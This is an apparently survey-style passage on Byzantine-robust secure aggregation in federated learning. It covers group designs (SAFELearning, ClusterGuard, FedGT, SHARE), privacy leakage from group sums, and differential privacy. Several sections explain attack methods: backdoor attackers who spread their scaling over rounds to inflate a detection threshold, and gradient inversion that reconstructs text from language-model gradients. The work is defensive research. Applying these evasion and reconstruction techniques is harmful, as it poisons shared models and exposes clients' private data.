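The extra steps do not make the system slow. With 1,000 clients, updates of 100,000 entries and 15 percent of clients dropping out, each client needed about 0.2 seconds of computation and transferred 1.33 megabytes, about one megabyte of which was the update itself. With only four groups, a client needed nearly six times as long, mainly because splitting its keys into shares takes longer in a large group. The server took a little over three minutes in both cases. Unlike in the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, the number of masks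 the server has to rebuild for each dropped client does not grow with the total number of clients.

Group size remains a compromise, as Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2025) point out in *ByzSecAgg*. Small groups give each client less privacy, while large ones make it easier to hide a malicious update among honest ones.

### The patient attacker

SAFELearning can detect attackers only if their groups' averages look different from the others. Zhang and colleagues assume that they will, because an attacker has to scale up its update to have any effect on the global model. If $a$ attackers out of $N$ clients want to replace the model in one round, each has to multiply its update by about $N/(\eta a)$. With 1,000 clients, 27 attackers and a step size $\eta$ of 1, the factor is 37. In a group of 37, one such update moves the group's average by the entire difference between the current model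 and the one the attacker wants.

An attacker can spread this change over many rounds. Zhang and colleagues found a minimum scaling factor for such attacks, but they tested only certain backdoors, so their result does not prove that every slow attack fails. Attackers who want only to reduce accuracy may not need to scale up their updates at all, since attacks such as "A Little Is Enough" stay within the normal spread of honest updates.

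Patience also helps attackers get past the threshold, which rises when recent rounds have had a larger spread. Suppose the threshold is 1.2 times the average standard deviation over the last five rounds. Attackers who keep the standard deviation just below the threshold can raise the threshold by about 6 percent per round and double it in 11 or 12 rounds. Zhang and colleagues recognise this danger but argue that the attackers' first appearance would be conspicuous, because the spread among honest groups normally shrinks as training proceeds.

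Attackers who take part from the beginning avoid this sudden appearance. When there were five of them, the server accepted updates from some in the first few rounds, when honest updates also varied widely, but later excluded them, and the backdoor disappeared from the model. A large number of permanent attackers did plant the backdoor, but the model then failed to learn its ordinary task. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure for the attackers, who wanted a working model with a hidden flaw, though it would be a success for an attacker who wants to prevent training.

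### Verifiable groups and a server with test data

*ClusterGuard* (Zhao, Wan and Guan, 2024) addresses a different weakness in the grouping, the risk that a dishonest server could put one honest client in a group with the server's accomplices. In each round, every client uses its private key to compute a random number and a proof that lets others check it. A formula uses all these numbers to assign clients to groups, so no single party can choose the groups. But it assigns each client separately, so group sizes vary, while the rest of the protocol assumes they are equal. With 100 clients and 25 groups, about 43 percent of the groups would have fewer than four members, the minimum in the learning tests. The protocol discards groups below the minimum.

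ClusterGuard also replaces the pairwise masks with a single mask per client, generated from a key so that the clients' masks add up to the mask of their keys' sum. In a simplified version, each client computes its mask by multiplying its key by the public number 12, modulo 101. Keys of 7 and 5 give masks of 84 and 60, which turn updates of 2 and 3 into 86 and 63. The clients use secret sharing to let the server learn only the sum of their keys, which is also 12. The mask for that sum is 12 × 12 = 144, or 43 modulo 101. The server subtracts 43 from 86 + 63 = 149 and gets 106, which is 5 modulo 101, the sum of the updates.

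In this simplified version, anyone who learned a mask could work out the key. The real function prevents this by using rounding and keys of 512 numbers, and the protocol removes the resulting small errors. A client's computing time hardly grows with the number of clients, though each client sends more data than it would with pairwise masks.

Like Zeno++, ClusterGuard requires the server to have its own data, in this case 500 clean examples. The server trains on them and compares each group's average with the resulting update. It rejects any group whose average points in a clearly different direction or has a largest entry of a very different size, even if this means rejecting every group. One clean group is enough in principle, so the Byzantine share can approach $1/m$, twice the limit for a median.

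Zhao and colleagues compared the system with SHARE when 20 percent of clients trained on false labels and the data were heterogeneous. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with 60 clients.

| System | Groups of 3 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 5 | Groups of 6 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARE | 33.6 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 28.4 |
| ClusterGuard | 65.4 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.1 |

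ClusterGuard performs far better at every group size, but the comparison does not specify which robust rule SHARE used. If it was Zeno++, SHARE had server data too. The 62 percent accuracy with groups of 10 also reflects the attack more than the defence. With 12 attackers and six groups, every group contains at least one attacker in about 54 percent of rounds, leaving no clean average to select. The accuracy is therefore another sign that false labels do little damage once honest updates dilute them.

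### Group designs of 2025 and 2026

Recent designs keep the two levels but change the parties or the hardware. *DSFL* (2025) splits the work between two servers, neither of which learns any individual client's parameters, and selects reliable contributions with a nearest-neighbour rule. Zhao and colleagues think designs that rely on several non-colluding servers are difficult to put into practice.

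*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) groups clients to protect against faulty aggregators rather than faulty clients. In each round, a public shuffling function assigns every client to exactly one of several aggregators, so that each update is hidden among a minimum number of others. If the aggregators chose their own clients, two of them could choose sets that differed by one client, and subtracting one sum from the other would reveal that client's update.

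*CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) replaces the masks with quantum states. Each client in a group receives one of several entangled quantum bits and rotates its phase by an angle that represents one entry of the client's update. The rotations add up in the shared state, and the server measures only their total. It repeats the procedure many times to estimate each sum, then applies a rule such as the median or Krum across the groups. Large entangled states are fragile, so groups of four or five clients suit the hardware as well as the robust rule. In simulations with noise, the small groups' states were more accurate than one state shared by all clients, and training was stable.

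The quantum states do not change how many groups a malicious client can contaminate. With groups of four, a median still requires fewer than one eighth of the clients to be Byzantine. The encoding also adds a weakness that affects all groups at once. To keep the total angle within range, every client reports the size of its largest entry, and all clients scale their angles by the largest number reported. If one malicious client reports a number 1,000 times too large, no group's total angle can exceed $\pi/1000$. The server then measures a 1 instead of a 0 at most about once in 400,000 attempts, so the honest updates practically disappear.

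## Overlapping and repeated groups

When each client belongs to only one group, the server can reject a suspicious group but cannot tell which member is malicious. If clients belong to several groups, the server can compare the results. A client whose groups all look suspicious is probably malicious, and the honest clients grouped with it can stay in training. But overlapping sums can reveal honest clients' updates. A server that knows the sum for clients 1, 2 and 3 and the sum for clients 1 and 2 can subtract the second from the first to get client 3's update.

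### Group testing

Group testing goes back to a 1943 paper by Robert Dorfman on finding the defective members of a large population. The tester combines items into groups and tests each group once, instead of testing every item. If defects are rare, most groups test clean, which clears every item in those groups. When the groups overlap, the pattern of results indicates which items are defective.

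In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to federated learning among a few dozen institutions, such as hospitals or banks. An assignment matrix has a row for each group and a column for each client, with a 1 wherever the client belongs to the group. Their smallest example has five clients and two groups:

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
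| First group | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second group | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group, and clients 2, 3 and 5 form the other. The server gets a secure sum from each group and tests it for signs of a malicious client. It uses the test results to estimate which clients are malicious, a step called decoding. It then removes those clients from training and takes a secure sum over the rest.

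If only the first group tests as contaminated, clients 2, 3 and 5 are cleared, and clients 1 and 4 are equally suspect. If both groups test as contaminated, client 2 is the main suspect, but the cause could also be a malicious client in each group. In this second case, if each client has a 20 percent prior chance of being malicious and each test has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, client 2 has a 62 percent chance of being malicious and each of the others has a 32 percent chance.

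The decoder expresses these probabilities as a log-likelihood ratio for each client,

$$L_i = \log \frac{\Pr(d_i = 0 \mid t)}{\Pr(d_i = 1 \mid t)}$$

where $t$ is the list of test results and $d_i$ is 1 if client $i$ is malicious and 0 otherwise. In the example, the ratio is −0.48 for client 2 and 0.76 for the others. One version of FedGT, the threshold decoder, flags every client whose ratio is below a threshold. The other, the count decoder, estimates the number of malicious clients from the number of clean groups and flags that many clients, starting with the lowest ratio. According to Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *FedGT*, the count decoder raises fewer false alarms but misses more attackers.

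The server needs a small set of labelled examples to test the groups, 100 in the experiments. It measures how well each group's combined model performs on them and reduces part of the model's weights to a single number, their first principal component. Groups with the same number of malicious clients tend to have similar values, so the server clusters the groups. It treats the cluster with the best average performance as clean and all other groups as contaminated.

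### Experiments with 15 and 30 clients

In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of 4, so each client belonged to about two groups on average. The matrix came from an error-correcting code, because finding malicious clients from test results resembles finding wrong bits in a message. The server ran the group tests only once, in the first round on MNIST and in the fifth on CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019, a collection of skin images. MNIST and CIFAR-10 were spread evenly over the clients, but the skin images were heterogeneous across them.

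Malicious clients relabelled one class of images before training, for example horses as deer or melanomas as harmless moles. On MNIST, this misled the model on only about 3 percent of the targeted digits, even with five attackers and no defence. The table shows the results for the other two datasets with five attackers, in percent. Attack success is the share of targeted images that the model misclassified as the attackers intended. RFA, by Pillutla and colleagues, approximates the geometric median through repeated secure averages.

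| Measure | No defence | RFA | FedGT, count decoder | FedGT, threshold decoder | Attackers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, CIFAR-10 | 38.4 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Attack success, ISIC2019 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 22.7 | 17.7 | 20.0 |
| Accuracy, ISIC2019 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 54.9 | 61.0 |

The threshold decoder nearly stopped the attack on CIFAR-10, but it also removed honest clients, which lowered accuracy. On ISIC2019, it reduced attack success more than removing only the five attackers would have. FedGT also removed some honest clients whose data was so one-sided that they too biased the model towards particular diagnoses. Removing them helps against the attack, but a hospital with unusual patients may be the kind of participant federated learning is meant to include.

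RFA did better against attackers who shifted every label by one to reduce overall accuracy. With five such attackers on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49.1 percent without a defence, 71.7 with the count decoder, 76.8 with the threshold decoder and 78.5 with RFA. The clients' data were similar in this test, so the false updates differed clearly from the honest ones and RFA's geometric median gave them little weight.

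With 30 clients, six of them malicious, in 12 groups of six, the threshold decoder performed almost as well as the perfect-knowledge baseline against the targeted attack and again beat RFA. Against the general attack, the decoder and RFA performed about equally.

FedGT also adds little communication. A round with group tests requires about twice the traffic of a plain secure sum, so running the tests once in 30 rounds adds about 7 percent in total. RFA triples the traffic in every round.

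### When decoding fails

FedGT relies on some groups being clean. Its test always treats the best-performing cluster as clean, so if every group is contaminated, the server clears the members of the least damaged groups, including the attackers among them. Xhemrishi and colleagues note that the decoder would flag all the clients if every group tested as contaminated, but the test they use cannot give that result. In the example with five clients, client 2 could contaminate both groups by itself.

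For the 15-client matrix, Xhemrishi and colleagues set the limit at five malicious clients. When five are placed at random, all eight groups are contaminated up to 20 percent of the time. A median across five separate groups of three clients tolerates only two malicious clients, but it does so wherever they are, which is a much stronger guarantee.

Wrong test results are another source of failure. Under the targeted attack, 5.4 percent of the group tests were wrong on MNIST, 9.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 19.5 percent on ISIC2019. The decoder was set to expect 5 percent throughout. This mattered little in a calculation with five attackers and random errors, where a combined measure of false alarms and missed attackers rose only from 0.15 to 0.17 as the true error rate increased from 1 to 20 percent. But errors on heterogeneous data are probably not random, because the same unusual clients would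 make their groups look contaminated each time. Against the general attack on ISIC2019 with five attackers, the threshold decoder reached 50.1 percent accuracy, compared with 52.3 percent for RFA.

Attackers can also evade a single round of testing by behaving honestly in that round and attacking later. FedGT's threat model excludes this by assuming that attackers corrupt their data before training and cannot adapt afterwards. This assumption is reasonable if a hospital has mislabelled records, but less so if an intruder controls its computers.

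Testing in several rounds would help. In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó (2025) extended FedGT to combine each client's ratios from different rounds. Repeating the same groups brought no improvement, so they used new groups each time. *SMTFL* (2025) describes a simpler method that gives all three members of a group the same score, based on whether their combined update makes the model worse. It regroups clients in later rounds and removes those whose total score falls too low.

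The server can learn something about individual clients even without special groups. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, ranked clients by the quality of their data using only the secure sum from each round. Different clients take part in different rounds, so the server can score each client by whether the model improved in the rounds it joined.

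### What the group sums reveal together

The server can add, subtract and scale the group sums as it likes. Xhemrishi and colleagues measure the resulting loss of privacy by the number $r$, the smallest number of clients in any non-zero combination of the sums. They conclude that FedGT gives the same privacy as a secure sum over $r$ clients. In the example with five clients, let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the two group sums and $u_i$ the update of client $i$. Every combination then has the form

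$$aS_1 + bS_2 = a\,u_1 + (a+b)\,u_2 + b\,u_3 + a\,u_4 + b\,u_5$$

If $a$ or $b$ is zero, three clients remain. If neither is zero, the combination contains all five clients, or four if $b=-a$, which removes client 2. So $r$ is 3 here, 4 for the matrix with 15 clients and 6 for the one with 30. In all three cases, $r$ equals the group size, so by this measure the overlap does not reduce privacy.

But the measure ignores the weights. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So et al., 2021) points out that a combination of two updates reveals one of them almost perfectly if its weight is much larger than the other's. The effect is noticeable even in the small example, where half of $S_1+S_2$ is client 2's update plus half of each of the other four. If the updates vary independently with the same variance $\sigma^2$, those four halves add a variance of only $4 \cdot \sigma^2/4 = \sigma^2$. A single partner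 in a group of two would add as much, whereas two partners in a group of three would add $2\sigma^2$. Client 2 is therefore no better hidden than in a pair, even though $r$ is 3.

The measure also leaves out the secure sum that FedGT takes at the end. Suppose both groups test clean and the server then adds up the same five updates. It can compute

$$S_1 + S_2 - (u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4+u_5) = u_2$$

and has client 2's exact update. A larger matrix need not have this flaw, but a privacy check must include every final sum the server might request. The clients could also train again before the final sum, which would help as long as their updates changed enough. The journal version adds an algorithm for forming groups without violating privacy. It also limits the privacy result to attackers who cannot control a client's behaviour during training.

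Client 2's group memberships make it both the easiest client to identify and the easiest to expose. Decoding can distinguish two clients only if they belong to different sets of groups. Clients 1 and 4 have identical columns in the matrix, so no test result can distinguish them, and they have the same weight in every combination of the sums. So and colleagues proposed a stricter privacy condition, under which any combination must consist of sums over at least $T$ clients with equal weights. They proved that this requires dividing the clients into batches of at least $T$ that always appear together. Under this condition, the server can trace an attack to a batch but not to an individual client.

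### Counting the equations in SHARE

SHARE, Velicheti and colleagues' system of random groups with a robust rule across them, can regroup the same updates several times within a training round. Each grouping of 60 clients into groups of 3 gives the server 20 sums, or 20 equations in 60 unknown updates. But the 20 sums always add up to the same total, so after the first grouping, each new one provides at most 19 independent equations. With $R$ groupings, the server has at most

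$$20 + 19(R-1) = 19R + 1$$

Three groupings give at most 58 equations, too few to determine all 60 updates. Four give up to 77, which may be enough.

The group sums from two groupings can never determine any client's update. If client 1's update were larger by 1, lowering the update of another member of its second group by 1 would restore that group's sum but change the sum of that member's first group. Raising the update of someone else in that first group by 1 would correct this. Since all groups are the same size, some chain of such changes always leads back to client 1's first group and leaves every sum unchanged, so the server cannot tell which updates are real.

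The server can still learn the difference between two clients' updates. If client 1 is grouped with clients 4 and 5 the first time, and client 3 is grouped with them the second time, subtracting the two sums gives $u_1-u_3$. With 60 clients in groups of three, about two pairs from the first grouping are together again in the second, on average. For a phone keyboard, the difference could show which words only one of the two users had typed.

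A third grouping can expose individual updates, although it takes a coincidence:

| Grouping | Relevant groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | clients 1, 4, 5 and clients 2, 6, 7 |
| 2 | clients 3, 4, 5 and clients 1, 6, 7 |
| 3 | clients 1, 2, 3 |

The pair 4 and 5 gives the server $u_1-u_3$, and the pair 6 and 7 gives it $u_1-u_2$. Adding both differences to the sum from the third grouping gives $3u_1$, and therefore $u_1$. The server can then compute $u_2$ and $u_3$ from the differences.

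Velicheti and colleagues used ten groupings by default in their additional experiments. These give up to 191 independent equations for 60 updates, so the server could almost certainly solve for every update despite the masks. It might as well collect the updates without masks and take their median, which withstands about three times as many malicious clients as a median across groups of 3.

Velicheti and colleagues do acknowledge that regrouping weakens privacy, but their estimates are a poor guide to how much. For $n$ clients in $c$ groups of $m$, they put the probability that the server can decode an update at the order of

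$$1 - \left(\frac{(m!)^c}{n!}\right)^R$$

For 60 clients in groups of 3, the fraction is about $4 \times 10^{-67}$, so the estimate is practically 1 even for a single grouping, which exposes no individual update. The estimate is correctly zero for one large group, but for small groups it cannot be used to tell a safe number of groupings from a dangerous one.

They also state that the server needs at least $n/c$ groupings to identify every update, which is three in the example, and suggest choosing $R$ and $c$ accordingly. The correct minimum is slightly higher because the group sums add up to the same total in every grouping. It is $(n-1)/(c-1)$, or 59/19, which rounds up to four. For groups of 10, the minimum is 12 instead of 10. The estimate is therefore cautious about when the server can identify every update, but the server may be able to work out one client's update from fewer groupings.

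### Similar updates in different rounds

Using one grouping per round only partly solves the problem. As training converges, a client sends nearly the same model in consecutive rounds. If the groups change each round, four late rounds can reveal almost as much as four groupings within one round.

So and colleagues studied this effect in ordinary secure aggregation, where a random set of clients takes part in each round. If the clients' models did not change, the server could almost certainly recover every model after about as many rounds as there are clients. Real models keep changing slightly, so the server can only estimate them. In a test with 40 clients, eight selected per round, the estimates made late in training were very close to the true models. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó recognise the same danger when FedGT uses different groups in successive rounds, and leave the design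 of safe sequences of groups as an open problem.

Batches prevent this for any number of rounds. For example, with eight clients in batches of 2, the server can select any two of the four batches for a round. It may eventually work out the sum for each batch, but it cannot separate the two members' contributions. However, a whole batch has to sit out if one member is offline. In a test on CIFAR-10, So and colleagues used 120 clients, 12 per round, with frequent dropouts. With similar data on every client, batches of 6 reached 65.0 percent accuracy, compared with 64.6 percent for random selection. Batches of 12 reached only 55.7 percent, because many rounds had no complete batch.

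### Fixed groups and scores without groups

For a design like SHARE, the equivalent remedy is to keep the same groups throughout training. Shuffling batches of 3 into larger groups would have no advantage, because the server could eventually solve for the batch sums. Collecting those sums directly would give the same privacy and let the server take the median over more averages.

Fixed groups make the first draw more important. With 12 malicious clients among 60, only about a third of random groupings leave a majority of groups free of attackers. In the other cases, the attackers could control the median throughout training, whereas regrouping each round would give the server some good rounds. Honest clients that share a group with an attacker also lose their influence permanently. With nine or fewer malicious clients, the median is safe under any grouping, so the only loss from fixed groups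 is the honest updates in contaminated groups. As a compromise, the server can use two groupings within a round and keep both for all later rounds. This never exposes a single update exactly, but it can reveal differences between updates.

Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, avoid group sums. They object that FedGT hides each client among fewer others. In their method, the server takes one secure sum over all clients and shares the resulting model and a set of test data. Each client can subtract its own update from the model and measure how well the model works without that update, and how well the update works alone. It reports a number that is high if the others do well without that client, and each client's score is based on the reports of all the other clients.

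In experiments with nine clients, one of which had trained on false labels, the attacker received the lowest score almost as often as under a method with access to every update. But this ranking depends on the attacker's own report. Suppose two honest clients report 1 each and the attacker truthfully reports 4. Before scaling, the honest clients each score 5 and the attacker scores 2. If the attacker reports 0 instead, its score remains 2, but the honest clients' scores fall to 1. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that clients can lower one another's scores in this way and suggest replacing the sum of the reports with a median. They designed the method for selfish clients who want a larger reward, and they assume clients neither collude nor try to disrupt training.

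## How much a group average hides, and what added noise changes

Group designs hide each client's update in an average, but an attacker can sometimes infer information about the clients' data from that average. How well an average of 3, 10 or 100 updates protects the clients depends on what the attacker knows and whether the server follows the protocol.

### Reconstructing data from a gradient

*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) outlines the usual attack, gradient inversion. The attacker knows the model and has a gradient $g$. It makes up random examples, computes the gradient $\check g$ that the model would produce for them, and keeps adjusting the examples to reduce $\lVert \check g - g \rVert^2$. Once the two gradients nearly match, the made-up examples often resemble the real ones that produced $g$.

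An attacker can sometimes recover an input exactly by dividing one gradient by another. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies the input $x$ by its weights and adds a constant, the bias. For a single example, the gradient is $\delta x$ for the weights and $\delta$ for the bias, where $\delta$ is the effect of the neuron's output on the error. If $x = (2, 4)$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the gradients are $(1, 2)$ and $0.5$, and dividing the first by the second gives $(2, 4)$.

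Averaging does not always mix the inputs thoroughly. Bouros (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, shows that the averaged gradient of such a layer, correctly scaled, is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights that add up to 1. Suppose a second example has the input $(6, 0)$ and a $\delta$ of 0.01 for the same neuron. The averaged gradients are $(0.53, 1)$ and 0.255, and dividing the first by the second gives $(2.08, 3.92)$, which is almost the first input. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) exploits this in the last layer of a classifier, which has one neuron per class. When there are far fewer examples than classes, a single example dominates most neurons' gradients.

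If all clients take one gradient step on the same number of examples, their average update is the same as the gradient of one large batch containing all their examples. Attacks on large batches therefore also show what a group average hides. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reconstructs text from the averaged gradients of language models. It uses patterns in the gradient to find likely words, assembles these into candidate texts, and picks the few whose gradients best add up to the observed one. The table gives the results for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The score measures how much of the original word sequence the attack recovers, and 100 is perfect. DAGER is an earlier attack.

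| Data and attack | 4 texts | 8 texts | 16 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DAGER | 58.4 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| Film reviews, SOMP | 89.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Short sentences, SOMP | 96.3 | 94.5 | 89.7 |

SOMP still recovered meaningful text from averages over 128 reviews, so a group of 16 clients with one text each would have little protection. But most clients hold more than one text, and a group of three clients with 50 texts each averages over more texts than any of these tests did. The attack is harder when clients take several training steps before sending an update, but Li and Li still recovered substantial information.

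### Leakage and the number of updates

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measure leakage as mutual information, the number of bits that the sum reveals about one client's update. They treat the other $N-1$ updates as noise. If all the updates are independent and follow the same normal distribution, this noise has $N-1$ times the variance of the client's own update, and the sum reveals $\frac12\log_2\frac{N}{N-1}$ bits in each independent direction. For gradients that are not quite normal, their limit for one round has a second term:

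$$I \le \frac{d^*}{2}\log_2\frac{N}{N-1} + \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B}$$

Here $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, $B$ is the number of examples in each client's batch, and $C$ is a constant. The next table gives the first term alone and how many Byzantine clients a median across the groups withstands when there are 1,000 clients in total.

| Updates in the average | Bits per direction | Bits for 10,000 directions | Byzantine clients withstood |
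|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 2,925 | 166 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 760 | 49 |
| 100 | 0.0072 | 72 | 4 |

For comparison, Elkordy and colleagues estimate that an MNIST digit contains 567 bits and a CIFAR-10 photograph 1,403. The limit for a group of 3 is therefore enough for two photographs, while the limit for a group of 100 is about a twentieth of one.

They also estimated the leakage in experiments with 2 to 50 clients. With more than 20 clients, one round revealed less than 5 percent of the information in a client's batch on CIFAR-10 and less than 2 percent on MNIST. Even a small percentage can be a substantial leak, since 5 percent of a 32-image batch is as much information as 1.6 whole images. The leakage also grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The theory assumes that all clients have similar data.

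The success of actual attacks may fall more slowly than this limit. *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs the links in clients' network data. On PubMed, a network of scientific papers, the attack ranked a real link above a false one 66 percent of the time with three clients and 61 percent with ten. Guessing would give 50 percent. On Citeseer, a similar dataset, the figure fell from 76 to 65 percent.

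### A server that fills the group

An honest-but-curious server can only work with the average it receives, but a dishonest one can fill a group with clients that collude with it. Elkordy and colleagues point out that only clients that stay in the round and do not collude count towards $N$. In a group of three with two colluding clients, $N$ is 1 and the third client has no protection.

If the server chooses the groups and each has 3 clients, it needs only two accomplices to expose every client in turn. Random grouping protects clients in large groups much more than those in small ones. Suppose the server controls 10 percent of a large population of clients. In groups of 3, an honest client has a 1 percent chance per round that both its partners are accomplices. If the groups are redrawn each round, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is 63 percent. In groups of 10, the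 chance that all nine partners are accomplices is one in a billion per round. Keeping the same groups of 3 throughout training would limit the risk to 1 percent, but an unlucky client would be exposed in every round.

A dishonest server can also suppress every client's update except the target's, or change the model it sends out so that the gradients are easier to invert. Suppression is easier in a small group because the server has fewer clients to exclude, although a protocol can withhold sums over too few clients.

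### Why a sum is not differentially private

Secure aggregation protects the messages behind a result, but, as *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) notes, it does not limit what the result itself reveals. Differential privacy does. Gu, Li and Xiong (2025), in *DP-BREM*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

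$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, replacing one patient's record with another can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is about 22,000 times. The guarantee can cover a single record, such as one patient's in a hospital's data, or a client's entire dataset. It holds even against an attacker who knows all the other data.

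A plain sum fails this test, because changing one record usually changes the sum, and an attacker who knows everything else can tell which record was used. Randomly choosing training examples adds some uncertainty, but *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) shows why this is rarely enough. In its counterexample, the last quarter of the entries is zero for three of the four clients, so that part of the sum is exactly the fourth client's entries. The same would happen to a phone user who was the only one in a group to type a certain word.

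Adding more clients does not reliably solve this problem. Each update is a weighted sum of the gradients of that client's examples, so the combined update of nine clients with 1,000 examples each can vary in at most 9,000 directions. A model may have millions of parameters, so a tenth client's update will usually have a component outside those directions, which the other nine updates cannot hide. Zhang and colleagues conclude that practical systems still need added noise.

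Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, give the server an easier task than reconstruction. It knows that a client sent one of two possible updates, $x$ or $x'$, and has to say which. If the sum of the other updates is roughly normal with covariance $\Sigma$, the difficulty depends on

$$\Delta = \sqrt{(x-x')^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-x')}$$

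and the best guess is wrong with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one of their examples, 20 other clients send entries spread evenly between −½ and ½, and $x$ and $x'$ are as far apart as possible. With $d$ parameters, $\Delta = \sqrt{12d/20}$. The server guesses wrong 11 percent of the time with 10 parameters, but only 0.7 percent of the time with 40. To keep the same protection, the number of clients would have to grow in proportion to the size of the model.

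This is compatible with the small leakage that Elkordy and colleagues measured, since choosing between two known candidates takes only one bit. But one bit is enough to reveal, for example, whether a hospital's data include a particular patient.

### What noise does to a robust rule

To provide differential privacy, a system adds random noise in proportion to the sensitivity of the result, the most that one record can change it. Robust rules do badly here. Gu and colleagues give the example of the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, where one value may change by at most 1. The mean can change by 0.2, but the median can change by 1 and so needs five times as much noise. With 1,000 values, the mean can change by only 0.001, while the median can still change by 1. (Giskard adds its noise to counts, which avoids this problem.)

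If the clients do not trust the server, each can add noise to its own update before sending it. This creates a second conflict because the noise helps false updates blend in, as already seen in the tests of Giskard. Suppose clients shorten their updates to a length of 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of a million entries. The noise vector then has a length of about $0.1\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 100$. An attacker's update could be 100 times as long as an honest update before noise is added and still not stand out.

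Averaging reduces the noise again. If honest updates $x_i$ have variance $s^2$ in some coordinate and each client adds independent noise $z_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$, the average over a clean group of $m$ clients has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (x_i+z_i)\Big] = \frac{1}{m^2}\cdot m\,(s^2+\sigma^2) = \frac{s^2+\sigma^2}{m}$$

But with larger groups, each Byzantine client contaminates a larger share of the averages. For a median across $k$ groups, $f$ of them contaminated, Allouah and colleagues bound the robustness coefficient by $4\big(1+f/(k-2f)\big)^2$. Multiplying this by the variance of a clean average bounds the squared error. The table shows this error bound for 1,000 clients, ten of them Byzantine, in units of $s^2+\sigma^2$.

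| Group size | Groups | Largest contaminated share | Variance of a clean average | Limit on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 5% | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 50 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 25 | 40% | 0.025 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 20 | 50% | 0.02 | none |

Groups of about 20 are best for the median in this example, but an ideal rule would not benefit from grouping. The smallest possible coefficient is $f/(k-2f)$, and with $k=n/m$, the error becomes $f(s^2+\sigma^2)/(n-2mf)$, which grows with $m$. The median benefits from grouping because it uses separate updates inefficiently.

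Secure aggregation changes this calculation because each client in a group can add just part of the noise. When clients add noise to their own reports and the server sees only the sum, $\varepsilon$ falls as more clients take part, an effect that *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) calls privacy amplification by aggregation. If the sum needs noise of variance $\sigma^2$, each of $m$ clients can add noise of variance $\sigma^2/m$, and the noise in the group's average has variance $\sigma^2/m^2$. With groups of 10, that is a hundredth of the noise variance in a separate update.

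The saving depends on the other group members being honest, since the server can subtract any noise that its accomplices added. If only $\tau$ members are sure to be honest, each client must add noise of variance $\sigma^2/\tau$. In a group of 3 that may contain two accomplices, each client must add the full $\sigma^2$, and the noise variance of the average falls by a factor of 3 instead of 9.

### DP-BREM+ and jointly generated noise

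Gu and colleagues avoid much of the conflict by adding the noise after the robust step. In DP-BREM, each client sends its momentum $m_{t,i}$, a running average of its gradients. The server applies centred clipping around the previous noisy result $\tilde m_{t-1}$, with a limit of $C$, and adds noise once to the total:

$$\tilde m_t = \tilde m_{t-1} + \frac1n\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n \operatorname{Clip}_C(m_{t,i}-\tilde m_{t-1}) + \text{noise}\Big]$$

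Their convergence bounds show why the order matters. Let $\rho$ measure the spread of honest gradients, $b$ the number of Byzantine clients and $\sqrt d\,\sigma$ the length of the noise. Ignoring constants, the error bound is $(\rho+\sqrt d\,\sigma)\sqrt{1+b}$ if clients add the noise, and $\rho\sqrt{1+b+\sqrt d\,\sigma}$ if the server adds it afterwards. With $\rho=1$, $\sqrt d\,\sigma=10$ and $b=8$, the bounds are 33 and about 4.4.

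DP-BREM requires a server that everyone trusts with the individual updates, a requirement that DP-BREM+ removes. Clients do the clipping themselves and split the results into shares, which let the other clients and the server check each vector's length without seeing the vector. The clients also generate the noise jointly, so nobody knows or controls its value, and the server learns only the noisy total. DP-BREM+ works as long as malicious clients are a minority. It doesn't need groups, because its robustness comes from the limit on each client's contribution.

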